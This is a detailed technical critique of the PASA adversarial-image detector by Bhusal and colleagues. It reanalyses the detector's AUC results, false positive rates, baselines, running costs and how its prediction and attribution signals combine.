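Bhusal and colleagues call PASA unsupervised, but steps 3 and 4 need adversarial images. The search they describe also can't produce their final value of 0.15 on CIFAR-10, because it starts at 0.1 and goes up in steps of 0.1.

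They also call PASA "attack-agnostic". *NeuroTrace* (2026) presents a detector based on records of a network's internal computation. It cautions that one version of the detector trained on samples of every attack in its test, so that version's scores don't establish that it is attack-agnostic in the strict sense. This caution applies less to PASA, which used adversarial images to tune a few settings and not to train a classifier.

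One of those settings is probably whether the detector flags large or small changes, and benign images alone aren't enough to decide that. Bhusal and colleagues write that PASA flags an image if a change exceeds its threshold. That rule suits MNIST, where the changes were larger for adversarial images than for benign ones. In their CIFAR-10 histograms, both changes were smaller for adversarial images, and they report similar behaviour on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The rule would miss most such images. They don't say which direction they used for each dataset.

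The rule for combining the two measurements is also unclear. In the description of the method, PASA flags an image if either measurement fails its test. In the description of the experiments, an image counts as benign if either measurement passes, so PASA flags it only if both fail. If each test wrongly flags 5% of benign images, independently of the other, the "either" rule flags 9.75% of benign images and the "both" rule flags 0.25%. *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*, a poster by Bhusal, Alam and colleagues that covers the same detector, gives the "either" rule.

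### The four other detectors

Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with feature squeezing, MagNet, an unsupervised version of ML-LOO, and the noise test from Yu and colleagues.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains autoencoders only on benign images and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. Ko and Lim later applied the same idea to attributions. MagNet can also run the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction and measure how much the class probabilities differ. This tests how stable the prediction is under the changes the autoencoder makes, and Meng and Chen found it more sensitive to powerful attacks than the reconstruction error. MagNet also has a reformer, which replaces the image with its reconstruction before classification and so can correct small attacks that MagNet doesn't detect.

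The comparison probably understates what MagNet can do. Bhusal and colleagues describe it as using reconstruction error alone, and they count detections but not corrected labels. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reconstruction error alone works only when the attack makes large changes, so MagNet also uses the classifier. Consistent with this, MagNet's AUC against PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet rose from 0.57 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 to 0.95 at 64/255. Meng and Chen tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Bhusal and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 design for ImageNet, whose images are far larger.

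The ML-LOO baseline flags an image if the interquartile range of its IG attribution is large, and doesn't use leave-one-out scores as the name suggests. Bhusal and colleagues chose IG because PASA uses it, although IG had worked less well than leave-one-out scores in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

The comparison includes the noise test from Yu and colleagues' detector but not the step counts. Bhusal and colleagues left those out because computing them requires full access to the model, although IG also needs the model's gradients. The omission matters a great deal for PGD. On ImageNet, the noise test caught 27% of PGD images at a limit of 8/255 and 5% FPR, while PASA caught 99.1%. Yu and colleagues reported 97.6% for their complete detector at nearly the same limit and the same FPR, but on a different network. PASA clearly beat the noise test, but the experiment doesn't show that it would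 beat the complete detector.

These are the average AUCs over all attacks and strengths:

| Dataset and network | Feature squeezing | MagNet | ML-LOO (IG) | Noise test | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
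| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

Bhusal and colleagues summarise PASA's advantage over rival detectors as 14 points of AUC on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure matches PASA's average lead over the best rival on the two networks. The CIFAR-10 figure matches only its lead on the ResNet, since on VGG it beat MagNet by one point. On MNIST, three of the four rivals did better than PASA.

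Many of the low averages come from detectors that test for change in the wrong direction, as feature squeezing did in the first section. Against PGD at 64/255 on the ImageNet ResNet, the noise test had an AUC of 0.02. Reversing its rule would raise that to 0.98, equal to PASA's score, but would also lower its AUC against BIM at 8/255 from 0.81 to 0.19. PASA's advantage on ImageNet therefore seems to come more from its scores changing in the right direction for more attacks than from measuring something the noise test can't. Bhusal and colleagues also tested each of PASA's two signals alone, and the results help explain how it does this.

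### Results by attack and strength

For each attack, Bhusal and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 correctly classified benign images and 1,000 adversarial images, and they repeated the test with ten random samples. Most AUCs varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between samples. This variation reflects only the choice of images, not differences in how the networks were trained. For ImageNet they used a subset with 3,000 validation images, so the ten samples probably overlapped heavily.

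All the attacks in the main test were untargeted L-infinity attacks. FGSM, PGD and BIM each had four limits, from 8/255 to 64/255. Auto-PGD and CW had a single limit of 0.15, and CW used $\kappa = 0$. The table shows PASA's AUC at the lowest and highest limits:

| Dataset and network | FGSM, 8/255 → 64/255 | PGD, 8/255 → 64/255 | BIM, 8/255 → 64/255 | Auto-PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
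| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.63 → 0.95 | 0.74 → 0.95 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.87 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.81 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0.51 → 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.65 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

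PASA did best against PGD on ImageNet, with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 at every attack strength. In the other tests on photographs, it detected strong attacks much better than weak ones. A limit of 64/255 lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which people would easily notice. The averages in the earlier table give those attacks the same weight as attacks at 8/255, where PASA's AUC for FGSM, PGD and BIM on the CIFAR-10 VGG network was only 0.63 to 0.74.

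The same dependence on attack strength makes it hard to compare PASA with newer detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its AUCs for PGD and FGSM fall roughly within the range of PASA's AUCs at perturbation limits from 8/255 to 64/255.

Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 changed PASA's AUC at 8/255 by at most 0.02 on every network. But the noise test's AUC on the CIFAR-10 VGG network fell from 0.58 to 0.11, perhaps because 40 steps had not finished pushing those images into the wrong class.

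On photographs, BIM was generally the hardest attack for PASA to detect. On the ImageNet ResNet at 8/255, PASA's AUC was 0.37, worse than guessing, while the noise test's was 0.81. The attack settings may partly explain this. BIM took ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so a pixel value could reach its limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction. PGD took 40 steps of that size. So at the same $\epsilon$, BIM probably changed the images less than PGD did and left them closer to the decision boundary.

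Something else may also be wrong with the BIM and CW images on ImageNet. MagNet had an AUC of 0.02 to 0.04 on both attacks, so almost every adversarial image had a smaller reconstruction error than almost every benign one. A change of at most 8 levels per pixel value shouldn't cause that, because reconstruction error varies widely between photographs, with grass much harder to reproduce than clear sky. The IG version of ML-LOO also scored low on these two attacks, at 0.11 to 0.19, compared with 0.57 to 0.75 on FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD.

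One possible cause is that the BIM and CW images were scaled or clipped differently from the benign ones. That would affect PASA too, since its noise depends on the range of pixel values. This is a guess, but PASA's ImageNet results for BIM and CW are less certain than those for PGD.

### Detection at a low false positive rate

A detector with a high AUC can still detect few adversarial inputs when its false positive rate is kept low. Against PGD at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA had an AUC of 0.83 but caught only 12.8% of the adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate. On the VGG network, its AUC was lower, at 0.74, but it caught 53.7% at the same false positive rate.

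The shapes of the two distributions explain the difference. On VGG, raising the FPR from 1% to 10% added fewer than two percentage points to the detection rate. About half of the adversarial images scored far above the benign ones, and the rest scored much like them. If half always score higher than benign images and the other half are indistinguishable from them, the AUC is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, very close to the measured value. On the ResNet, the same increase in FPR raised detection to 52%, so the adversarial scores there shifted moderately as a group.

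PASA caught 58.8% of the BIM images at 64/255 on the ImageNet ResNet at 1% FPR, but its AUC was only 0.62. The images it caught account for about 0.58 of that AUC, which leaves about 0.04 for the other 41%. Those images must have scored lower, on average, than roughly 90% of benign ones. Flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones might have caught many of them.

The ranking of detectors can also change when they are compared by detection rate at a low FPR instead of by AUC. PASA had the best AUC against CW on the CIFAR-10 VGG network, at 0.82, compared with 0.71 for MagNet and 0.66 for feature squeezing. At 1% FPR, however, PASA detected 6.8% of the adversarial images, while feature squeezing detected 14.6% and MagNet detected 26.4%. Bhusal and colleagues write that PASA consistently has high detection rates at low FPRs, but this is true mainly for PGD on ImageNet, Auto-PGD, and FGSM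 at the larger perturbation limits.

All these rates use thresholds set on validation images, so the FPR on test images can differ from the intended FPR. Bhusal and colleagues compared the two and found that PASA came closest to its intended FPR on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The noise test had the lowest FPR on CIFAR-100. They attribute some of MagNet's high detection rates to excess false alarms.

When a detector catches every adversarial image, its AUC gives a minimum for its real FPR. If it flags a share $f$ of the benign images, every adversarial image scores higher than at least $1 - f$ of the benign ones, so the AUC is at least $1 - f$ and the FPR is at least $1 - \text{AUC}$. MagNet caught 100% of PGD images on MNIST at a supposed FPR of 1%, but its AUC was about 0.95, so its real FPR was about 5% or more. PASA caught 100% of FGSM images at 32/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet with an AUC of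 0.98, so its FPR was about 2% or more.

The "either" rule would produce an FPR of 2% if PASA's two tests each flagged a different 1% of benign images. Under the "both" rule, the FPR could exceed 1% only if the thresholds worked less well on the test images. An FPR of 2% is therefore modest evidence that the experiments used the "either" rule. The evidence isn't stronger because Bhusal and colleagues don't explain how they combined the two measurements into the single score that an AUC requires.

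Even an FPR of 1% is high for most uses. Against CW on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, PASA had an AUC of 0.98 and caught 82.2% of adversarial images at 1% FPR. Suppose again that one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 inputs, PASA would then catch about 82 of the 100 adversarial ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 benign ones:

$$\frac{82.2}{82.2 + 999} \approx 7.6\%$$

About 8% of the alarms would be real. At an FPR of 2%, about 4% would be real. For half of them to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.08%. Only about four of 5,000 benign images would lie beyond the threshold for that rate, too few to set it reliably.

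*CausAdv* (2024) presents a detector that checks how well an image's features match a prototype of its class. It reports detection rates of 66% to 100% on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 29.82%. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, at most one alarm in about 300 would be real. Such a detector might still be useful if each alarm led to a quick second check, but not if each one blocked a user or required a person to step in.

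### Running costs

Bhusal and colleagues measured the average cost of each detector over 1,000 images:

| Detector | Time per image | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.7 ms | 1,263 s |
| Noise test | 5.1 ms | 5 s |
| Feature squeezing | 8.5 ms | 8 s |
| PASA | 15.6 ms | 15 s |
| ML-LOO (IG) | 54.0 ms | 53 s |

PASA takes about three times as long per image as the noise test, because each IG attribution requires many gradient calculations. It can still process about 64 images per second on the 2017-era graphics card used in the tests. All five detectors needed between 2.6 and 2.8 GB of memory.

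The reported time for ML-LOO is odd. The IG version should be faster than PASA because it computes one attribution per image, while PASA computes two. The reported time may be for the original leave-one-out version.

For every detector except MagNet, the set-up time is almost exactly 1,000 times the time per image, so it seems to cover a single pass over 1,000 images. PASA uses 5,000 images, which would take about 78 seconds for each noise level in the search. The set-up time also leaves out the time to create the adversarial images used to choose the noise level.

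### Explanations for the weak results

PASA detected BIM and CW attacks poorly on MNIST, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62. Bhusal and colleagues blame the images' low resolution. They argue that a 28×28 image has few features, so IG produces few scores and the attribution responds less to noise.

The paper's results don't support this explanation. PASA had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 against FGSM and PGD on the same 28×28 images. Its lowest AUC, 0.37, was on ImageNet, where each image has about 190 times as many input values. The size of the attack doesn't explain the MNIST results either, because BIM at 64/255 was much harder to detect than PGD at 8/255.

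The good MNIST results also call for some caution. A limit of 8/255 is only about an eighth of the one Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. At that limit, the classifier may still have labeled many of the altered digits correctly, in which case they weren't adversarial. Bhusal and colleagues report success rates only for the PGD attack in their detector-aware tests, so PASA may partly be detecting faint patterns on a plain background, whether or not those patterns mislead the classifier.

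They also suggest that PASA works better on deeper networks, since its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.93 for the ResNet and 0.80 for VGG. But these networks have almost the same depth, at 18 and 16 layers. They differ more in accuracy, at 92.5% and 84.9%, and only the ResNet has shortcut connections. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap in AUC.

PASA's other acknowledged weakness is against attacks that limit the L1 or L2 norm of the perturbation. Against L2 PGD at 64/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC was 0.59. The other four detectors had lower AUCs, between 0.38 and 0.55. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is also less effective against an L1 attack, even when the attacker doesn't know about the defense.

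Bhusal and colleagues think that such attacks change the input too little to noticeably affect IG. That explanation doesn't quite fit PASA, which measures how the altered image responds to noise and doesn't compare its attribution with the original's. A small change could still matter indirectly, by leaving the image in a region of input space much like the one around a benign image. The team is now looking into hidden activations, which they say these attacks still alter significantly. The ML-LOO results give some reason to expect this to help.

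The L2 test was also much milder than the L-infinity tests. An L2 limit of 64/255 allows a distance of 0.25, about a sixth of the average L2 distance for L-infinity PGD at 8/255. Roth and colleagues found that benign CIFAR-10 images lay 0.27 from the nearest decision boundary on average. If the distances were similar on this ResNet, many of the L2 attacks would have failed to change the label, and an AUC near 0.5 would be partly correct behaviour. Finding out whether PASA has trouble with L2 attacks or just with small ones would require comparing both kinds of attack at the same L2 distance, using only images that fool the classifier.

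## Experiments that separate the two signals

To find out what each of PASA's two measurements contributes, Bhusal and colleagues tested prediction sensitivity alone and attribution sensitivity alone, and compared them with the combination. They used the same six image networks as in the main test and all of its attacks except Auto-PGD, leaving 13 combinations of attack and strength per network. They reported only AUCs, so the detection rates of the single signals at a fixed FPR are unknown.

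These are 15 of the 78 sets of results:

| Dataset and network | Attack | Prediction alone | Attribution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD, 8/255 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, LeNet | CW | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM, 8/255 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FGSM, 32/255 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD, 8/255 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
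| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BIM, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | FGSM, 32/255 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD, 32/255 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | PGD, 8/255 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | PGD, 64/255 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | PGD, 8/255 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM, 64/255 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
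| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD, 8/255 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | BIM, 8/255 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CW | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

### Strong FGSM and MNIST

The clearest case of overlap is FGSM at 32/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where each signal alone has an AUC of 0.99. If a detector catches a share $t$ of the adversarial images at an FPR of $f$, its AUC can't be more than $ft + (1-f)$, because it catches at most $t$ at lower FPRs and at most everything at higher ones. Turned round, this gives

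$$t \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \mathrm{AUC}}{f}$$

The lowest AUC that rounds to 0.99 is 0.985, so at an FPR of 10% each signal detects at least 85% of the images. Each misses at most 15%, so at least 70% of the images are detected by both. The results at 64/255 are almost the same.

On MNIST, prediction sensitivity alone had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 against FGSM and PGD, and adding attribution sensitivity never raised it. Against BIM and CW on MNIST, both signals did badly, with AUCs between 0.34 and 0.56, and combining them still gave only 0.38 to 0.58.

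### Signals that point the wrong way

PGD gave very different results on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Prediction sensitivity had an AUC of 0.13 at 8/255 and 0.08 at 64/255, while attribution sensitivity scored 0.88 and 0.98. On the ImageNet ResNet, attribution sensitivity was the one below chance, with an AUC between 0.13 and 0.23 against PGD, while prediction sensitivity scored 0.78 to 0.83. The MobileNetV2 results mostly match those of the ImageNet ResNet, so the type of network doesn't determine which signal fails. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests differ in dataset, image size and noise strength, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

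Of the 156 single-signal AUCs, 43 are below 0.5. Against BIM at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, reversing the prediction score would raise its AUC from 0.09 to 0.91, above the 0.83 of attribution sensitivity. But the reversed score would have an AUC of only 0.01 against FGSM at 32/255. The advantage of attribution sensitivity on this network is that its AUC is above 0.5 for all the attacks.

These results also contradict the idea that the two changes are proportional, which Bhusal and colleagues derived for a single-layer network. If the scores were proportional, their AUCs would be equal for every attack, or would always sum to 1 if one score were reversed in the detector. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUCs of 0.13 and 0.88 for PGD rule out the first case, and the AUCs of 0.99 and 0.99 for FGSM rule out the second.

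The same two pairs limit what the histograms from the previous section can show. Both changes there were smaller for adversarial CIFAR-10 images than for benign ones. If the detector used the same direction for every attack, that pattern could hold on this ResNet for FGSM or PGD, but not both. A fixed direction seems much more likely, because choosing the direction separately for each attack would have turned the AUC of 0.13 into 0.87.

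On CIFAR-100, the better signal depends on the strength of the attack. As the PGD limit rises from 8/255 to 64/255, attribution sensitivity goes from 0.38 to 0.54, 0.74 and 0.88, while prediction sensitivity stays at 0.62 or 0.63. Attribution sensitivity rises similarly against BIM, from 0.36 to 0.79. Against PGD on this network, attribution sensitivity is worse than chance below 16/255, almost useless near it, and works well above it. A designer who tuned the detector only on strong attacks would miss this problem.

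### Which signal suits which attack

Bhusal and colleagues write that on CIFAR-10, prediction sensitivity detects FGSM better, while attribution sensitivity detects PGD and other attacks better. Neither of their two CIFAR-10 networks shows both differences.

On the ResNet, attribution sensitivity was at least as good as prediction sensitivity against FGSM at every strength, with 0.87 compared with 0.77 at 8/255 and practically no difference from 16/255 upwards. Attribution sensitivity was also far better against PGD and BIM, and slightly better against CW. On VGG, prediction sensitivity was better against FGSM at the three higher limits, but also against PGD at those limits, with 0.74 compared with 0.51 at 32/255. Attribution sensitivity was better against PGD only at 8/255, where both signals were close to chance. Prediction sensitivity was also better against CW, with 0.79 compared with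 0.61.

The statement seems to combine the FGSM results from one network with the PGD results from the other. Both ImageNet networks show the opposite pattern at every strength, with attribution sensitivity doing better against FGSM and prediction sensitivity doing better against PGD. Knowing the attack is therefore not enough to choose a signal.

### What combining the signals adds

These are the average AUCs over the 13 settings for each network:

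| Dataset and network | Prediction alone | Attribution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

On MNIST and the CIFAR-10 ResNet, one signal alone does about as well as both. A designer who knew this in advance could drop attribution sensitivity on MNIST and avoid computing Integrated Gradients. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the designer would still have to compute them, because attribution sensitivity is the signal to keep.

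The combination beat the better single signal in 49 of the 78 settings, tied with it in 18 and did worse in 11. Many of these differences are too small to mean much, since AUCs in the main test commonly varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between samples of images. The combination was better by at least 0.05 in 29 settings and worse by at least 0.05 in three. Of the 29 gains, 19 were on the two ImageNet networks, and the largest was 0.19, for PGD at 8/255 on the ResNet.

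The three larger losses were against BIM at 8/255 and 16/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-100. In all three, one signal tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. Adding a bad signal can lower the score even if the good one is unchanged, because the two share a fixed FPR. Suppose attribution sensitivity catches 600 of 1,000 adversarial images at an FPR of 5% and 500 at 2.5%. If a combined detector at 5% uses half of its false positives on a prediction signal that catches only ten other images, it will catch 510 in total, 90 fewer than attribution sensitivity alone at 5%.

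Bhusal and colleagues describe some of these results too favourably. They write that the combination consistently beats both single signals on CIFAR-10, but it did worse than one of them in seven of the 26 settings. They also write that both signals perform well on average on VGG, where the averages are 0.68 and 0.59. They describe the effect of attack strength too unfavourably, writing that detection generally gets worse as the attacks get stronger. The AUC of the combined score rose between 8/255 and 64/255 in 15 of the 18 series of FGSM, PGD and BIM results.

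Some combined AUCs also differ from those in the main test, although the detector and attacks should be the same:

| Dataset and network | Attack | Main test | Separate-signal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | CW | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD, 8/255 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD, 16/255 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD, 32/255 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | BIM, 32/255 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

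A different sample of images is an unlikely cause, since the reported variation in the main test is only 0.01 or 0.02 for these settings. Perhaps the noise strength or the trained network was different. The gaps on VGG are larger than the gain from combining the signals there, which was at most 0.07, so the VGG results are weak evidence about the value of a second signal. The other four networks are much more consistent, with combined AUCs that differ from the main test by at most 0.03, apart from one difference of 0.06 on CIFAR-100.

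### How two weak scores can work well together

The ImageNet results for PGD look strange at first. Attribution sensitivity does worse than guessing, yet adding it to a fairly good prediction signal produces a nearly perfect detector. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Higher scores are meant to be more suspicious:

| Image | Prediction score | Attribution score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
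| Benign 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Benign 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Benign 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Adversarial 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Adversarial 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Adversarial 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Adversarial 4 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The adversarial image has the higher prediction score in 13 of the 16 pairs of one adversarial and one benign image, an AUC of 0.81. It has the higher attribution score in only 6 pairs, an AUC of 0.38. Subtracting one score from the other separates the groups completely. The two scores rise and fall together on benign images, and the adversarial images don't fit this relationship even though most of their individual scores are unremarkable. Plotted against each other, the scores would form two parallel lines, one for each group.

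A detector that thresholds each score separately can't use this pattern. With both thresholds set at 4, which no benign image exceeds, the prediction score flags two adversarial images and the attribution score flags none. In this example, attribution sensitivity helps only as a reference for judging the prediction score.

The adversarial images that PGD produces on ImageNet could also fall into two separate groups. Suppose 78% of them have prediction scores above those of all benign images and attribution scores below them, and the other 22% have the reverse. The AUC would then be 0.78 for the prediction score and 0.22 for the attribution score, very close to the values for PGD at 8/255 on the ImageNet ResNet. A detector that flags an image if either score is high would catch every adversarial image.

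The signals detect different images only under the second explanation. Measuring each signal's detection rate separately at a low FPR would help distinguish the two explanations. If the signals detect separate groups of images, prediction sensitivity alone should detect about 78% of the images at an FPR of 1%, and attribution sensitivity alone about 22%. Under the first explanation, both rates could be much lower.

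### What the combined AUC reveals about the rule

The code that Bhusal and colleagues released should contain the missing rule for combining the two measurements into one score, and the published numbers also narrow down what that rule could be.

The combined score is unlikely to be a plain difference like the one in the example. A difference would do badly when both scores are high, as they tend to be for FGSM at 64/255 on the ImageNet ResNet, but the combined AUC there was 0.95, compared with 0.70 and 0.93 for the single signals. A rule refitted for each attack is also unlikely. For BIM at 8/255 on the same network, it would have learned to reverse both signals, which would have given each an AUC of at least 0.73, but the combined AUC was 0.35.

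The two rules that the paper describes, "flag if either test fails" and "flag only if both fail", have a mathematical limit. At any given FPR, a detector with the "either" rule can't catch more images than the two signals would catch separately at that same FPR, added together. Averaging over all FPRs gives

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{either}} \le \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{prediction}} + \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{attribution}}$$

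The same limit applies to the "both" rule, by a symmetric argument about the benign images that the detector clears. For PGD at 32/255 on the ImageNet ResNet, the two AUCs are 0.83 and 0.13, so the limit is their sum, 0.96. The combined AUC is slightly higher, at 0.98. Bhusal and colleagues could have used some other rule to calculate it, but new random noise or a new sample of images in each run could also explain such a small excess.

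If the combined detector did flag an image whenever either signal did, the ImageNet results would be strong evidence that the signals catch different images. Images that both signals flag count twice in the sum of the two signals' AUCs but only once in the combined AUC. For PGD at 8/255, the sum is 1.01 and the combined AUC is 0.97, so at most about 4% of the adversarial images, averaged over all FPRs, could have triggered both signals.

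BIM at 64/255 on the same network also fits this reading, since 0.47 and 0.16 add up to exactly the combined AUC of 0.63. However, MagNet's extremely low scores suggest that something may be wrong with the BIM images on ImageNet. Under the "both" rule, the two signals would instead differ in which benign images they clear. The false positive rates in the main test slightly favour the "either" rule, so complementary signals on ImageNet are plausible but unproven.

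### Why AUC can't measure overlap

Apart from extreme cases like these, two AUCs give almost no information about whether the signals catch the same images. An AUC depends on the set of scores that the adversarial images receive, but not on which image has which score. Suppose there are four adversarial images, and each signal scores two of them above all benign images and the other two in the middle of the benign range. Both AUCs are 0.75, whichever two images each signal scores highly. But a detector that uses both signals catches only two images if the signals give their high scores to the same pair, and all four if the pairs don't overlap.

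The same problem arises with detection rates. Suppose each signal catches 600 of 1,000 adversarial images at an FPR of 5%. The results can fall anywhere between the first and last columns here:

| Adversarial images | Most overlap | Independent signals | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 600 | 360 | 200 |
| Caught by prediction only | 0 | 240 | 400 |
| Caught by attribution only | 0 | 240 | 400 |
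| Caught by neither | 400 | 160 | 0 |
| Caught by at least one | 600 | 840 | 1,000 |

False alarms also add up, as they did for the three tests of Yu and colleagues. If each signal wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 benign images, the two together flag between 50 and 100, so the designer has to tighten both thresholds to get back to 50. If each signal then catches 500 of 1,000 adversarial images, the two together catch between 500 and 1,000, or 750 if they are independent. If both catch the same 500, they can do worse than one signal at its original threshold.

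It is tempting to assume independence when the real overlap is unknown, but this can be wrong by several percentage points in either direction. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers, contains a rare direct check. It counts an attacked image as handled safely if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. The three classifiers had all had adversarial training, and the attacks took the detector into account:

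| Labelled correctly | Flagged by the detector | Either, if independent | Either, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 77.4% |
| 12.7% | 63.7% | 68.3% | 74.6% |
| 55.9% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% |

The detector and classifier complemented each other better than chance for the first two classifiers, but for the third, their errors overlapped more. If the 73.0% covers all attacked images, the detector flagged about 82% of the images that the third classifier labelled correctly but only 62% of those it got wrong, which are the ones that matter. The same arithmetic applies to two stability signals, although these numbers come from a classifier and a detector.

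### The measurements that would settle the question

A direct answer would require a table with one row per image, listing the attack and its strength, whether the image fooled the classifier, and whether each signal flagged it at the same FPR. Counting the rows for each attack would give the four numbers in the overlap table above. The same table for benign images would show whether the two signals' false alarms overlap. The designer would have to fix the direction of both tests beforehand, because reversing a signal after seeing the results makes it look better than it is.

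The table would also need a control for random noise. PASA uses one noisy copy of each image, so two runs of the same prediction test with different noise would flag partly different images. Attribution sensitivity adds distinct information only if it disagrees with prediction sensitivity more than two runs of prediction sensitivity disagree with each other. Testing a second noisy copy is also the obvious practical alternative, because it takes much less compute than two IG attributions.

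Existing methods are enough for these experiments. At PASA's measured speed, processing 1,000 benign images and 13 sets of 1,000 adversarial images for one network would take less than four minutes, not counting the time to create the attacks.

### Later image studies

No image study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of prediction and attribution sensitivity or published such a table. The closest analysis of individual images, *Unity is strength* (2021), concerns other signals. It combines three detectors, each of which scores an image at four hidden layers, and compares the ensemble with each detector alone in 24 settings. The ensemble did better overall.

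The paper also plots the test images by their 12 scores for one setting, DeepFool attacks on photographs of house numbers. Most adversarial images form a group of their own, but some share a narrow zone with benign images, and others are scattered deep among the benign ones. All three detectors perform poorly on those last images, so combining them can't help much. The plot uses t-SNE to reduce 12 dimensions to two, which introduces distortion. Prediction and attribution sensitivity are only two numbers, so a scatter plot would show their joint distribution without distortion.

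Newer image detectors mostly develop one kind of signal further. *GradID* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of gradients at the network's last layer, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it detected all images from three attacks and at least 92.7% from the others. It uses gradients, as many attribution methods do, but it doesn't measure how an attribution changes under a probe.

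*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses only the prediction signal. It combines the margin with an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change. These correspond to the margin and steepness that determine the flip rate in the simple noise model. On ImageNet, its two detectors caught at least 98.8% of adversarial images at every attack strength, but the paper claims only that the FPR stays under 55%. At an FPR near that limit, a second signal would help more by clearing benign images than by catching more attacks.

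Boughdiri and colleagues review detectors that transform the input and criticise most of them for relying on a limited set of instability measures. Their own detector, AEGIS, adds other signals but does not use attributions.

The most direct recent comparison of prediction stability and explanation stability comes from network security. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) scores both from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully stable. Under one attack, a model built from many decision trees scored about 0.98 for its predictions but only 0.06 to 0.16 for its SHAP explanations. The paper concludes that the two kinds of stability are distinct and should be measured together. But, like the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, this result mostly concerns inputs that kept their correct label, and it measures how far the attack moves the explanation, not how far a probe would move it.

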